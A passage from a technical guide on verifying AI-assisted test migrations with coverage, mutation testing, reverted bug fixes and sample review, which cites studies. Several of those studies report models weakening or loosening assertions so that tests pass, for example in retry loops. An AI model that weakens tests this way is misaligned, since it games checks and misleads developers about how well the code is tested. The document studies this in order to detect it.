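| Test with an empty body | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The first four tests all have full coverage. Deleting the only assertion from the third test changes neither its coverage nor the number of faults it catches, because both faults, a missing button and a mislabeled one, already stop the test at the click. Branch coverage wouldn't help, since the cart has no branches. But coverage does expose the test that returns early, because that test never runs the code inside `remove`.

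### Falls and rises

A test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs, apart from faults such as syntax errors that stop the whole file from loading. If the old test ran a line and the new one doesn't, the new test can't catch the faults that the old one caught there. A fall in coverage is therefore a good reason to investigate. Unchanged coverage only means that the new test could still catch those faults.

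Some decreases in coverage are harmless. If the team removes a test of the cart's `empty()` method because no button calls it, coverage of that method should fall. The table matching old tests to new ones should already include the reason.

Coverage can also rise without any improvement in the tests. React Testing Library renders child components, so tests that previously used shallow rendering will run more of those components' code after the migration, even if no assertion checks their output.

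### Why totals hide losses

Suppose a project has 20,000 statements and its old suite runs 16,000 of them, or 80%. The new suite no longer runs 100 statements in the billing code, but it runs 150 statements in child components that the old suite didn't. Total coverage rises to 80.25%, although the tests can no longer catch any fault in those 100 billing statements.

Overlap between tests hides other losses. If 40 tests render the cart, a team could empty one and the other 39 would still run the rendering code. Total coverage falls only if the emptied test ran a line that no other test runs, and many tests in a large suite run no such line.

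It's better to compare each old test with its replacement. Jest can run a single test by name and save its coverage:

```sh
npx jest Cart.enzyme.test.jsx -t 'Remove takes one item out' \
  --coverage --coverageReporters=json --coverageDirectory=coverage/old

npx jest Cart.rtl.test.jsx -t 'Remove takes one item out' \
  --coverage --coverageReporters=json --coverageDirectory=coverage/new
```

A short script can then list the statements that the old test ran and the new one didn't. This works only if the production code is the same in both runs, which is another reason to freeze it. If the model merged two old tests into one, the script should combine their coverage before comparing it with the new test's.

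In Python, the plugin pytest-cov can record which tests ran each line of code, for the whole suite in one run, with the option `--cov-context=test`. Pytest also runs unittest tests, so the same tool can measure the suite before and after a migration from unittest to pytest. A team with thousands of tests could start by comparing whole test files and look at single tests only where a file has lost coverage.

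Coverage of the test files themselves also shows which assertions never ran, such as those after an early return or inside a loop over an empty list. Jest leaves test files out of its coverage reports by default, but the `forceCoverageMatch` setting includes them.

### A study that relied on unchanged coverage

Alves and colleagues checked whether migrated tests had kept their original intent. They reasoned that a change in code coverage would probably mean the model had written a test that worked but differed from the original.

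They started from the 923 migrations that Alves and Hora had collected, but could use only tests that still existed in projects they could build and run. This left 40 tests from seven projects. In about half of the excluded cases, the test file still existed, but developers had since removed the test or substantially changed its logic. Thirty of the 40 were simple migrations that needed little more than new assertions, and the other 10 involved things like shared setup, mocks or network access.

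Alves and colleagues put each of the 480 migrated versions, one at a time, into its project's existing suite, ran it, and measured the coverage of the whole project. In all 233 cases where the migrated test passed, coverage was unchanged, at 39% for Ansible, 33% for Cookiecutter, 94% for HTTPie and 62.96% for beets. They concluded that the migrations had "preserved the test behavior".

The coverage figures are weak evidence for this. Everything else in the suite stayed the same, so total coverage could fall only if the old test had run some line that no other test ran. Removing an assertion usually wouldn't lower coverage. Even an assertion that runs production code, such as `assert cart.total() == 20`, could be removed without lowering it if another test called `total`. Three of the four published figures are also whole percentages. In a project with 50,000 statements, one percentage point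 is 500 statements, so rounding could hide the loss of everything a single test ran.

As a control, the researchers could have replaced each test with an empty one and measured coverage again to see how much the measurement could detect. If coverage had stayed the same for most tests, the comparison couldn't have distinguished a faithful migration from no test at all.

The 233 passes are also less varied than they appear. They come from at most 23 different tests, because three of the seven projects had no passes. Ansible alone accounts for 167 of the passes. Most of these migrations were probably faithful, since 185 of the 233 were simple and the models mostly translated line by line, but the best evidence for that is the text of the tests.

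The overall pass rate of 48.5% is weak evidence of how well migrations work today. One project, redis-py, accounted for 156 of the failures because all 13 of its tests failed with every model, prompt and setting. Without it, the pass rate would have been 72%. The models are also old, and they had no retry loop.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the study most often cited against coverage. They drew 31,000 random subsets from the test suites of five large Java programs, taking 1,000 subsets of 3 tests from each program, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They then measured each subset's coverage and counted how many mutants it caught.

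They expressed the second number in two ways. One was the share of all mutants that the suite caught, which naturally rises as a suite runs more code. The other counted only mutants in code that the suite ran and gave the share of those it caught, which measures how thoroughly the suite checks that code. The table gives the Kendall correlations with statement coverage when suites of all sizes are pooled. These measure how closely the suites' ranking by coverage matches their ranking by mutants caught.

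| Program | Share of all mutants | Share of mutants in code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In HSQLDB, a database system, the test suites with more coverage were less thorough in checking the code they ran. Some of their tests ran a lot of code but caught few of its faults.

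Bigger suites have higher coverage and also catch more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes next compared only suites of the same size. The correlation between coverage and faults caught always fell. For Joda Time it dropped to about zero, while for Apache POI the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants caught fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Branch coverage and a stricter measure gave much the same results as statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point to code that needs more tests, but high coverage doesn't show a suite is effective.

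*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, appeared to contradict them. It compared the suites of hundreds of different projects and found that statement coverage predicted the share of mutants caught better than other kinds of coverage. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce argued that developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it is good enough, whereas researchers tend to compare many suites for the same program.

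Holmes and Gopinath were later among the researchers who tried to resolve the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They argued that comparing only suites of equal size is misleading. Developers raise coverage by adding tests, so coverage and size rise together, and holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. Developers also don't aim for a fixed number of tests, and a random sample of 30 tests doesn't resemble a suite that somebody designed.

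Chen and colleagues also pointed out that when a study records only whether a suite caught one particular fault, the correlation between that yes-or-no result and a continuous measure can't reach 1. The maximum is about 0.8 if half the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 if 90% or 10% of them do. A correlation that looks weak may therefore be close to the highest possible value. This limit affects a later study of real faults, but it doesn't directly apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each suite caught.

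In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Java projects. They built suites by repeatedly adding a test that increased coverage, and these suites caught the faults more often than random suites of the same size. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing which tests to add. But when they removed tests from suites that caught a fault, keeping coverage the same, the smaller suites were substantially less likely to catch it.

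For a migration, that last result matters more than the correlations, which describe suites whose coverage differs. After migrating, a team often has two suites with the same coverage and wants to know whether they catch the same faults.

### The same coverage without the assertions

Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, tested this almost directly. They took the suites of 11 Java projects and switched off the assertions. Each assertion still ran with the same arguments, so any production code it called ran too, but the test ignored the result. The researchers compared what each test ran before and after, and confirmed that coverage hadn't changed. They then ran both versions of each suite against the same mutants. These are the results for five of the projects:

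| Project | Mutants caught with assertions | Mutants caught without |
|---|---|---|
| commons-csv | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| commons-cli | 90.6% | 48.6% |
| commons-codec | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| jfreesvg | 44.0% | 10.0% |
| jfreechart | 27.7% | 14.4% |

Removing the assertions lowered the share of mutants caught in all 11 projects. The suites still caught some mutants, mainly because those faults made the program crash. No real migration would lose every assertion, but the experiment shows how much fault detection a suite can lose without any change in coverage.

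Rahman and colleagues also looked for the same problem in the developers' original suites. At each two-way branch, they forced the code to take the other path and ran the tests that reached it. For 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests had run, this changed what the program executed, but no test failed. Even among methods in which every branch outcome had run, a third had at least one outcome they could change without any test failing.

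One method in commons-cli builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests ran all eight of its branch outcomes, but seven could change without causing a test to fail, because the assertions checked only that the text existed and how it began. A migration can introduce the same weakness by replacing an exact comparison with a loose pattern.

Tests can fail to detect a change for reasons other than a weak assertion. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 such cases. In 11, the test would have needed a different input to reveal the change, and in another 8, the change didn't affect any result that mattered. Only two were visible differences that the tests didn't check. Many of these gaps would therefore exist before a migration too, so a team would need to measure the old suite to know which were new.

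### Methods that could be empty

A cruder version of this experiment removes a whole method body at a time. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, call a method "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but none of them fails when its body is gone. Their example is a small calculator:

```java
Calculation calc = new Calculation();   // starts at 0
calc.add(6);
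assertTrue(calc.isEven());
```

This test runs every line and branch of the calculator. If somebody deletes the body of `add`, the test still passes because the value stays at 0, which is also even.

Niedermayr and colleagues searched for such methods in 14 Java projects. If a method returned a number, text or a true-or-false value, they tried two fixed return values in turn, such as 0 and 1, and counted the method as tested if either made a test fail. An average of 11% of methods were pseudo-tested in the projects with unit tests, which check a small piece of code. The average was 35% in the projects with system tests, which run much of the program at once, and one of those projects reached 71%. They concluded that coverage is a usable indicator for unit tests but not for system tests.

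This may be relevant to the move from Enzyme to RTL, because a test that renders a component with all its children is closer to a system test than a shallow Enzyme test is. Coverage might therefore be a poorer guide to the new suite than to the old one, although these Java results don't show by how much.

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018, *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*) repeated the work on 21 projects with more than 28,000 methods and found pseudo-tested methods in every project. They also reviewed 101 of these methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. A pseudo-tested method can be minor, such as one that writes to a log.

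In a migration, it is therefore useful to list the methods that have become pseudo-tested. If emptying a method made the old suite fail but doesn't make the new one fail, that is a specific loss that a person can inspect. In the cart example, the RTL test only checks that the cart is present, so `remove` is pseudo-tested because the cart stays on the page even if the button does nothing.

This check only finds large losses. If the new test looks for `/2 items/i` instead of exactly "2 items", it still fails when `remove` is empty, because the page shows "3 items". The method then counts as tested, even though the pattern would also accept "12 items".

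### Counting only code that affects an assertion

Another approach changes the definition of coverage. *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) proposed counting a statement only if it runs and influences a value that an assertion checks. A tool finds these statements by dynamic slicing, which means recording the run and tracing backward from each assertion to the statements that contributed to the checked value.

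In the faithful cart test, the text "2 items" depends on the subtraction in `remove`, so the subtraction counts toward checked coverage. In the RTL test that only checks for the cart, the trace reaches the statement that returns the page but not the subtraction. Checked coverage would therefore differ between the two tests, although their ordinary coverage is the same.

Statement coverage can be much higher than checked coverage. Jeon cites an example from Schuler and Zeller in which statement coverage is 83% and checked coverage is zero, because no computed result reaches an assertion. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that in Schuler and Zeller's experiments on seven open-source projects, an average of 24% of the statements that ran didn't influence any assertion. When they removed assertions, checked coverage responded more strongly than either statement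 coverage or the share of mutants caught.

But a test can pass despite a fault in code that influences a value it checks. Rahman and colleagues compared slicing with their own method on six projects. Slicing counted 2,531 branch outcomes as checked, but for 482 of them, or 19%, no test failed when the researchers forced the opposite outcome. Slicing also missed 4,763 outcomes for which a test did fail. In some cases the change crashed the program before it reached an assertion, and in many others the code ran inside the assertion call, which the slicing tool didn't analyze.

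Checked coverage also can't reveal a looser comparison. The string `'2 items'` and the pattern `/2 items/i` check the same text, so the same statements count as checked either way. The tools are also hard to use, even for Java, the language these studies examined. The slicing tool that Rahman and colleagues tried gave no result for 3 of their 11 projects.

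## Comparing which faults the old and new tests catch

Coverage shows whether the new tests run the same code as the old ones, but not whether they would fail if that code were wrong. A team can find out by deliberately adding a fault to the production code and running both suites. If the old suite fails and the new one passes, the migrated tests no longer catch that fault.

### How mutation testing works

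Mutation testing automates this. A tool makes many slightly faulty copies of the production code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if every test passes. Most tools create the faults with fixed rules called mutation operators, such as replacing `+` with `-`, replacing `>=` with `<`, or emptying the body of a function. The computer scientist Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a class paper in the early 1970s. The *mutation testing* entry in the consultancy Thoughtworks' technology guide recommends tools such as Stryker and Pitest for finding "perpetually green" tests, which pass no matter how the program's logic changes.

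The usual result is a mutation score, the share of mutants that the suite kills. A migration needs more detail, because the team has to know which tests kill which mutants. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose all the production code that the old tests run, including child components and helper functions.
2. Generate the mutants from the frozen version of that code.
3. Run both suites on the unchanged code and set aside any test that fails there.
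4. Run the old suite on every mutant and record each test that fails.
5. Run the new suite on the same mutants.
6. List the mutants that only the old suite kills.

For the Enzyme tests of the cart, the configuration for Stryker, which works with JavaScript, could look like this:

```json
{
  "testRunner": "jest",
  "jest": { "configFile": "jest.enzyme.config.js" },
  "mutate": ["src/Cart.jsx", "src/pricing.js"],
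  "reporters": ["json"],
  "disableBail": true
}
```

By default, Stryker stops testing a mutant once one test has failed. With `disableBail`, it records every test that fails. The team then runs Stryker again with a Jest configuration that selects the RTL tests. A short script matches the mutants in the two reports by file, position and replacement text.

The old and new tests need to run against the same mutants. *Keeping Mutation Test Suites Consistent and Relevant with Long-Standing Mutants* (2023) warns that scores aren't directly comparable if a team generates a new set of mutants for each release.

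### Three mutants of the shopping cart

Suppose the migrated cart test still checks the page but loosens its callback check from `toHaveBeenCalledWith(2)` to `toHaveBeenCalled()`. The table compares this test with the old Enzyme test on three mutants.

| Change to the cart | Old Enzyme test | New RTL test | Mutant killed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `this.state.count - 1` becomes `this.state.count + 1` | fails | fails | both |
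| `onChange(count)` becomes `onChange(this.state.count)` | fails | passes | old test only |
| The button's text changes from "Remove" to nothing | passes | fails | new test only |

In the middle row, React hasn't updated `this.state.count` yet when the callback runs, so the cart reports 3 items instead of 2. The old test catches this, but the new one accepts any number. This fault shows which assertion somebody needs to restore.

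Each test kills two of the three mutants, so their mutation scores are the same. The new test also catches the missing label, but that doesn't make up for the lost check of the callback.

### How totals hide losses

Suppose a tool generates 200 mutants. The old suite kills 150 and the new suite kills 148, so the score falls from 75% to 74%. It looks as if the migration has lost two mutants, but the full comparison might be:

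| | New suite kills it | New suite misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite kills it | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Old suite misses it | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The new suite misses 12 mutants that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. A team that looks only at the total scores can't distinguish this from a loss of 2 with no gains, or a loss of 52 with 50 gains.

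The same effect appears in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), which ran several sets of tests on 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed. The benchmark's own tests killed 77.1% of the mutants and the agents' tests killed 68.1%. But the agents' tests killed 5.2% that neither the benchmark's tests nor the earlier versions of the test files caught. The benchmark's tests must therefore have killed at least 14% that the agents' tests missed (the 9-point difference plus the 5.2%).

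### Mutants that change nothing

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. This line belongs to a function that finds the highest price:

```js
if (price > highest) highest = price;    // original
if (price >= highest) highest = price;   // mutant
```

The two versions differ only when the prices are equal, and then the mutant replaces a number with the same number, so no test can kill it. Such mutants are called equivalent, and the correct mutation score excludes them.

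Identifying equivalent mutants is difficult, and models aren't necessarily good at it. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) reviewed 122 mutants that a model had labeled equivalent and that the model's tests hadn't killed, and found that simple tests could kill 98 of them.

A paired comparison mostly avoids this problem. A mutant can't be equivalent if it caused a test to fail, so if 16 of the 200 mutants are equivalent, they must be among the 40 that neither suite kills. Leaving them out raises the scores to 82% and 80%, but the 12 losses and 10 gains stay the same. The main exception is a flaky test that failed during that run for another reason, so it is worth running the old test again on each apparent loss.

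Several mutants may be duplicates with the same effect, so 12 mutants that the old tests caught and the new tests miss could all come from one missing assertion. Reviewers should group these mutants by the old assertion that caught them before deciding how serious the losses are.

### Losses that a team can accept

An Enzyme test can kill a mutant that no user would notice. Suppose the cart also sets a private value called `touched` when someone presses Remove, but nothing in the program reads it:

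```jsx
this.setState({ count, touched: true });
```

A mutation operator changes `true` to `false`. An old test that checks `wrapper.state('touched')` fails, while the RTL test passes because the page looks the same. If the team agrees that `touched` has no purpose, it can add this mutant to the faults it has chosen to stop detecting.

In the example with 200 mutants, a reviewer might find that 7 of the 12 losses affect only private data like this. The other 5 might come from two missing assertions that the team needs to restore, one about the callback and one about a product's price.

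The reviewer should check what reads the private data before calling a loss harmless, because a value that never appears on the page may still go into an order or a saved file.

### Which weakened tests the comparison finds

Mutants can expose several kinds of weakened test that leave the test count and the coverage unchanged.

| Weakened test | Mutant that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A check of the callback is missing its `await` | The callback never runs |
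| A mock replaces the real `total` function | `total` subtracts prices instead of adding them |
| A check for absence looks for the wrong text | The error message always appears |
| The test expects "NaN items" because its setup is wrong | Remove adds an item |

The comparison is less reliable for loosened assertions. A tool using the usual operators might reverse the subtraction in `remove` or empty the function. Both versions of the cart test would fail on those mutants, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the loosened check of the callback. The pattern `/2 items/i` has the same problem. A mutant would have to produce something like "12 items" or "-2 items" to pass the pattern but fail the exact-text check, and a standard operator is unlikely to create one.

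A model that is given the tests can more often write faults that those tests miss. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, 2026) measured how many mutants, or deliberately faulty programs, passed a basic set of tests but failed a larger one. It used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the model was given the basic tests, 87.7% of its mutants on HumanEval and 79.1% on MBPP met this criterion. Without the tests, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%, and a rule-based tool's rates were 4.4% and 5.7%.

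A team could adapt this by showing a model the new RTL test and asking for faults that the test would miss. The team would then run the old test on each fault and keep the ones it catches. These faults are useful for finding losses, but the team can't use them to estimate how common losses are, because the model chose them to get past the new test.

### Research on rewritten tests

Parsai and colleagues proposed mutation testing as a check on rewritten tests in 2015. In their salary example, the original test killed one of two mutants and the rewritten tests killed neither. They also examined a case from the open-source project Codec, where developers had split up a large test class. The number of mutants killed stayed the same for every production class, so they concluded that the developers had rewritten the tests correctly.

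They also noted that comparing mutation scores has a weakness, which they called masking. If a rewritten test stops killing a mutant that another test still kills, the score doesn't change.

MeteoR, a plugin for the programming environment Eclipse, compares the results in more detail. *Moving towards a Mutant-Based Testing Tool for Verifying Behavior Maintenance* (2023) describes the plan for the tool and a manual trial on Apache Commons CSV, a Java library for reading and writing tables. The researchers deliberately broke a loop so that it checked the first item repeatedly instead of each item in turn. The test still passed, but the mutation results changed.

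In 2024, Teixeira, Silveira and Guerra reported a case of masking in *METEOR*. They disabled the second of two assertions in a test from the same library. Neither the mutation score nor the status of any mutant changed, because other tests killed the same mutants. MeteoR detected the change by comparing the lists of tests that killed each mutant and finding that the altered test was missing from one of them.

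A masked loss does no immediate harm, but the suite will miss the fault if somebody later deletes the other tests that still catch it. A team can fix the losses for the whole suite first, then use the lists for individual tests to decide what to read next.

*Mutation Testing in Test Code Refactoring*, a 2025 evaluation, tested MeteoR on a catalog of common ways to reorganize tests. MeteoR detected changes in behavior in most scenarios, but missed some when the rewriting changed how the tests handled dependencies, the other code that the tested code relies on. That limitation matters for migrations from Enzyme to RTL, which often change which child components a test renders and which functions it mocks.

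One likely reason for such misses is that the tool creates mutants only in the class under test. If a new test replaces the cart's `total` function with a mock, mutants of the cart component won't reveal that the test no longer runs the real function. The procedure starts with all the code that the old tests run so that it also includes mutants of `total`, which will.

### Tests that models have rewritten

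No published study appears to have compared which faults tests catch before and after a model moves them from one framework to another. Alves and colleagues could have done so, because they could run both the original and the migrated tests in working projects, but they measured only passes and coverage. Research on models that tidy up existing tests has often relied on coverage too. For instance, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes UTRefactor, a tool that removed 89% of the detected style problems from the tests of six Java projects. Coverage didn't change for the tests that still passed, but that doesn't show whether they caught the same faults.

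*Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* used GPT-5.4 to look for weakened assertions in repaired tests. One of the researchers checked 382 repairs without seeing the model's results, and the researcher's results matched the model's on 375. Of those 375 repairs, 7 (about 2%) had weakened the test. This is one of the few measured rates for model-edited tests, although it covers repairs after a code change, not migrations.

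The model's 98% agreement rate is weak evidence that it can detect weakened repairs. So few repairs were weakened that a judge that approved every repair would have agreed with the researcher in roughly 96–98% of cases. The number of weakened repairs that the model missed would be more informative.

The closest experiment to a paired comparison is by Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*. They removed one assertion from each of 500 human-written Java tests, had models write a replacement, and compared the mutants that the replacement killed with those that the original had killed. One method asked the model once, while another, ChatAssert, returned errors to the model and let it try again.

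| Method, with GPT-5-mini | Replacements that passed | Mutants killed, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| `assertTrue(true)` | not reported | 42% |
| One attempt | 61% | 92% |
| Retry loop (ChatAssert) | 73% | 86% |
| One attempt with better context (DCAware) | 88% | 93% |

The last column covers only the 183 tests for which all the methods produced a passing replacement. The retry loop produced more passing tests but weaker assertions, and tests that first passed in later rounds tended to have the weakest ones. In one example, the model replaced a check for exactly one connection with a check for more than zero, and then with a check that the connection manager existed. DCAware, Li and colleagues' method, instead gave the model selected code and values from a running program before the model wrote the assertion.

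Even an assertion that is always true scored 42%, because some mutants make a test crash before it reaches the assertion. The retry loop's score of 86% therefore overstates how much the replacement assertions catch. With 42% as the baseline, the retry loop kept about 76% of what the assertions added, compared with 86% for a single attempt. The score also counts mutants that the original assertion missed, so gains can offset losses, as in the totals above.

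These results support the concern about late passes, but the loss could be smaller in a migration. A model doing a migration can read the old assertion, while the models in this experiment had to work out what to check. GPT-5-mini is also well behind current models.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check for tests that agents wrote from scratch. They ran each set of tests on working code, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that did nothing. In one task, the stub for a function that processes email always returned 0. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the program had already handled, for which 0 was the right answer, so it passed on both versions. A test that marked unread messages as read would have failed on the stub. Like the search for pseudo-tested methods, this check finds only large losses, but it takes little enough computation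 to run on every migrated test.

### Writing new tests instead of translating old ones

Instead of translating the old tests, a team might ask a model to write new ones from the production code. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, show how different the result can be. For each of eight models, they selected 100 short programs for which the model had written tests that all passed. They then made small changes to the programs and had a fresh copy of the model write tests for each changed version.

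Some edits changed what the program did, for example by replacing addition with subtraction. On average, only 66.5% of the new tests passed on those programs. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, over 99% ran the changed code and would have passed on the original program. Even after harmless edits, such as adding an empty `else` block, the average pass rate fell to 79%.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from their training instead of understanding the code they were given. The failures after harmless edits support this. The other failures are harder to interpret, because a test that passes on the original and fails when addition becomes subtraction has caught a mutant. Nothing in the models' input indicated that the researchers regarded the changed behavior as correct.

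The tests also changed a great deal between versions. Haroon and colleagues matched tests that ran the same lines. The average match rate was 29.3% after changes in behavior and 18.1% after harmless changes. Tests that a model writes from the code alone are therefore a poor substitute for translations of the old tests, even if they reach similar coverage.

When a model can revise its tests until they pass, the tests can instead follow the code too closely. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They chose faults that the projects' existing tests missed but that some test could catch. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code and had up to six rounds to make them pass. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior,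 passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault.

Mutation testing wouldn't expose this problem, because it treats the current code as correct. A test that requires the cart's faulty text "1 items" can still kill many mutants, so the team also has to compare the expected values in the old and new tests.

### Cost and sampling

The time needed to test the mutants is roughly the number of mutants times the number of tests run on each, times the average length of a test. In the 2023 trial of the MeteoR approach, each run covered eight Java classes and took about 12 minutes. The trial used 782 mutants, with an average of 6.7 tests for each. At 7 tests per mutant and half a second per test, 20,000 mutants would take about 19 hours on one processor, or a little over an hour on 16.

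To find out what the migration lost, the team only needs to run the new suite on the mutants that the old suite killed, since the new suite can't lose a fault that the old one never caught. In the earlier example, this leaves 150 of the 200 mutants. These runs won't show which mutants only the new suite kills.

A large project can start with a random sample of mutants. If the old suite killed 300 sampled mutants and the new suite misses 6 of them, the estimated loss is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1–4%. The true uncertainty is greater if many of the mutants come from the same few functions, because one missing assertion can then account for several losses. The sample won't locate most of the weakened tests. To find more, the team can select a few mutants for each old test, starting with tests of important code such as billing.

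A team can also show the model the faults that the old tests caught and the new ones miss. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that marks each surviving mutant (a deliberately introduced fault that the tests missed) beside the relevant line of code and has a model strengthen the assertions. A team that does this should withhold some mutants from the model for a final check, since the model may write assertions that catch only the faults it has seen.

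### How well mutants represent real faults

Mutants are useful only if tests that kill them also tend to catch real bugs. *Teralizer* (2025) cites earlier research that found such a correlation. But *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that rule-based mutation operators often fail to capture the variety of real faults. A real bug may involve a misunderstood requirement, a missing feature, or two components that each work alone but use different date formats, and changing one operator in the code rarely produces a bug like these.

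A paired comparison depends less than a mutation score does on how closely the tool's faults resemble real ones. If the old test catches a fault and the new one doesn't, the loss is real even if nobody would make that exact mistake. The resemblance matters more when the comparison finds no losses, because the new tests may still miss kinds of faults the tool didn't create.

### Undoing past bug fixes

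A project's history contains real faults that developers have already found and fixed. To reuse one, the team removes the fix from the current production code, leaves the tests alone, and runs both suites. In the command below, `FIX` stands for the commit, or saved change, that contains the fix:

```sh
git diff FIX^ FIX -- src ':(exclude)*.test.*' | git apply -R --3way
```

If the old suite fails and the new one passes, the migration has lost protection against a bug that has already occurred. These cases are easier to discuss than mutants because the faults are known to be possible. If neither suite fails, the case provides no evidence about the migration.

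Many bug fixes come with a test that fails without the fix. Searching the history for commits that change both source and test files is a good way to find candidate fixes to remove. The team should select these fixes before looking at the new tests. It should also check that the old suite fails for the expected reason, because removing an old fix can break code written later.

Some fixes can't be undone cleanly because the surrounding code has changed too much. The rest may come mostly from stable parts of the project, so the results won't represent all its past bugs. But even 20 or 30 usable cases are worth running, because they include complicated faults that a mutation tool wouldn't produce.

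### Running both suites on new changes

During a parallel run, the CI server runs both the old and new suites on every change to the production code. Salesforce did this for two months. The faults in these changes are real and current, and nobody selected them with the tests in mind.

In a parallel run, most changes provide no evidence about lost detection because both suites pass. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about comparing two versions of a program: finding a difference proves that they aren't equivalent, but finding none in a limited number of runs is much weaker evidence that they are. The useful measure of a parallel run is therefore how many times the old suite caught a real fault, not how many weeks or changes have passed.

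Suppose the old suite catches n faults and the new suite catches them all. If the new suite misses a share p of such faults, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults caught by both suites, with no misses | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
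| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if the new suite catches all 40 faults that the old one caught, it could still miss about 7% of what the old suite would catch. The 7% figure assumes that the faults are independent and resemble later ones, so ten failures caused by the same mistake should count as one. If 2% of changes contain a fault that the old suite catches, collecting 40 would take about 2,000 changes.

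If only the old suite fails, someone has to check why. The new suite may have missed a real fault, or a developer may have renamed private data that only an Enzyme test could access. If both suites fail, someone has to check that the change was faulty, because a deliberate change to the page can also break both.

Developers often run the tests on their own computers and fix mistakes before the code reaches the CI server, so saving the results of those local runs would provide more cases to compare. The main drawback of a parallel run is that developers have to maintain two suites. A team migrating from Enzyme also has to stay on React 17 until the run ends.

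### Recovering deleted tests

Many teams delete each old test as soon as its replacement passes. They can still make the comparison later if the old files are in the version history. The team finds the commit that replaced the test, opens a separate copy of the project from just before it, and adds the new test to that copy. Here `MIGRATION` stands for the commit that replaced the old test:

```sh
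git worktree add ../before-migration MIGRATION^
cd ../before-migration
git show MIGRATION:src/Cart.test.jsx > src/Cart.rtl.test.jsx
npm ci
npm install --no-save @testing-library/react@12 \
  @testing-library/user-event @testing-library/jest-dom
```

The old test needs the software versions from that time, which `npm ci` installs from the project's lock file. Version 12 of React Testing Library works with React 17, so both tests can run on the same component. If the migration also added a label to the production code, the team has to copy that change too. Once both tests pass, the team can generate mutants and compare the results as usual.

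Parsai and colleagues used the same approach for Codec, whose developers had changed the tests and the production code together. They copied the rewritten tests back to the earlier production code, so that any difference in the results would come from the tests.

The comparison works best with the new test as it was when the migration finished. Today's version may cover features added later and so fail on the old component for reasons unrelated to the migration. If developers have since corrected a weakened assertion, today's version would also hide the original mistake. To check whether its current suite still has the gap, a team can compare the two versions of the new test, or add the same fault to the current component and run today's test on it.

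## Checking a sample of migrated tests by reading them

Counts, coverage and mutants show where the two suites differ, but a person has to decide whether a difference matters, and a loosened assertion may not show up in any of the three checks. Most teams won't read thousands of migrated files closely, so they read a sample. The conclusions a team can draw from the sample depend on how it chose the files and how many mistakes its reviewers overlook.

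### Reading one file

A migration changes almost every line, so opening the whole old file beside the new one is better than reading a diff. The reviewer reads the old test first and writes down what each assertion would reject. In the cart test, for example, the callback check rejects every value except 2. Reading in this order makes it harder to accept a new assertion just because it looks sensible.

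The reviewer then finds the counterpart of each assertion, using the matching table if the team has one, and checks that the inputs, mocks and actions are the same. Suppose the new cart test ends like this:

```jsx
expect(screen.getByText(/2 items/i)).toBeInTheDocument();
expect(onChange).toHaveBeenCalled();
```

Both lines look looser than the originals. To confirm this, the reviewer breaks the cart by hand, one fault at a time, choosing faults that only the suspect assertion could catch:

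```jsx
<p>{this.state.count === 2 ? 12 : this.state.count} items</p>   // first fault
this.props.onChange(99);                                        // second fault
```

With the first fault, the page correctly shows "3 items" before the click but "12 items" after it. The old test fails and the new one passes, as they do with the second fault. No developer would write either line by accident, but the lines only have to show what the assertions accept. A cruder fault, such as deleting the button, would stop both tests at the click, before either suspect assertion ran.

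After undoing the change, the reviewer records a verdict and lists the faults they tried. A verdict of "faithful" covers only those faults, so the next reader can use the list to see what was checked.

### What a reader can notice

Some problems are in the old test, and a faithful translation carries them over. Here is an Enzyme test for the cart:

```jsx
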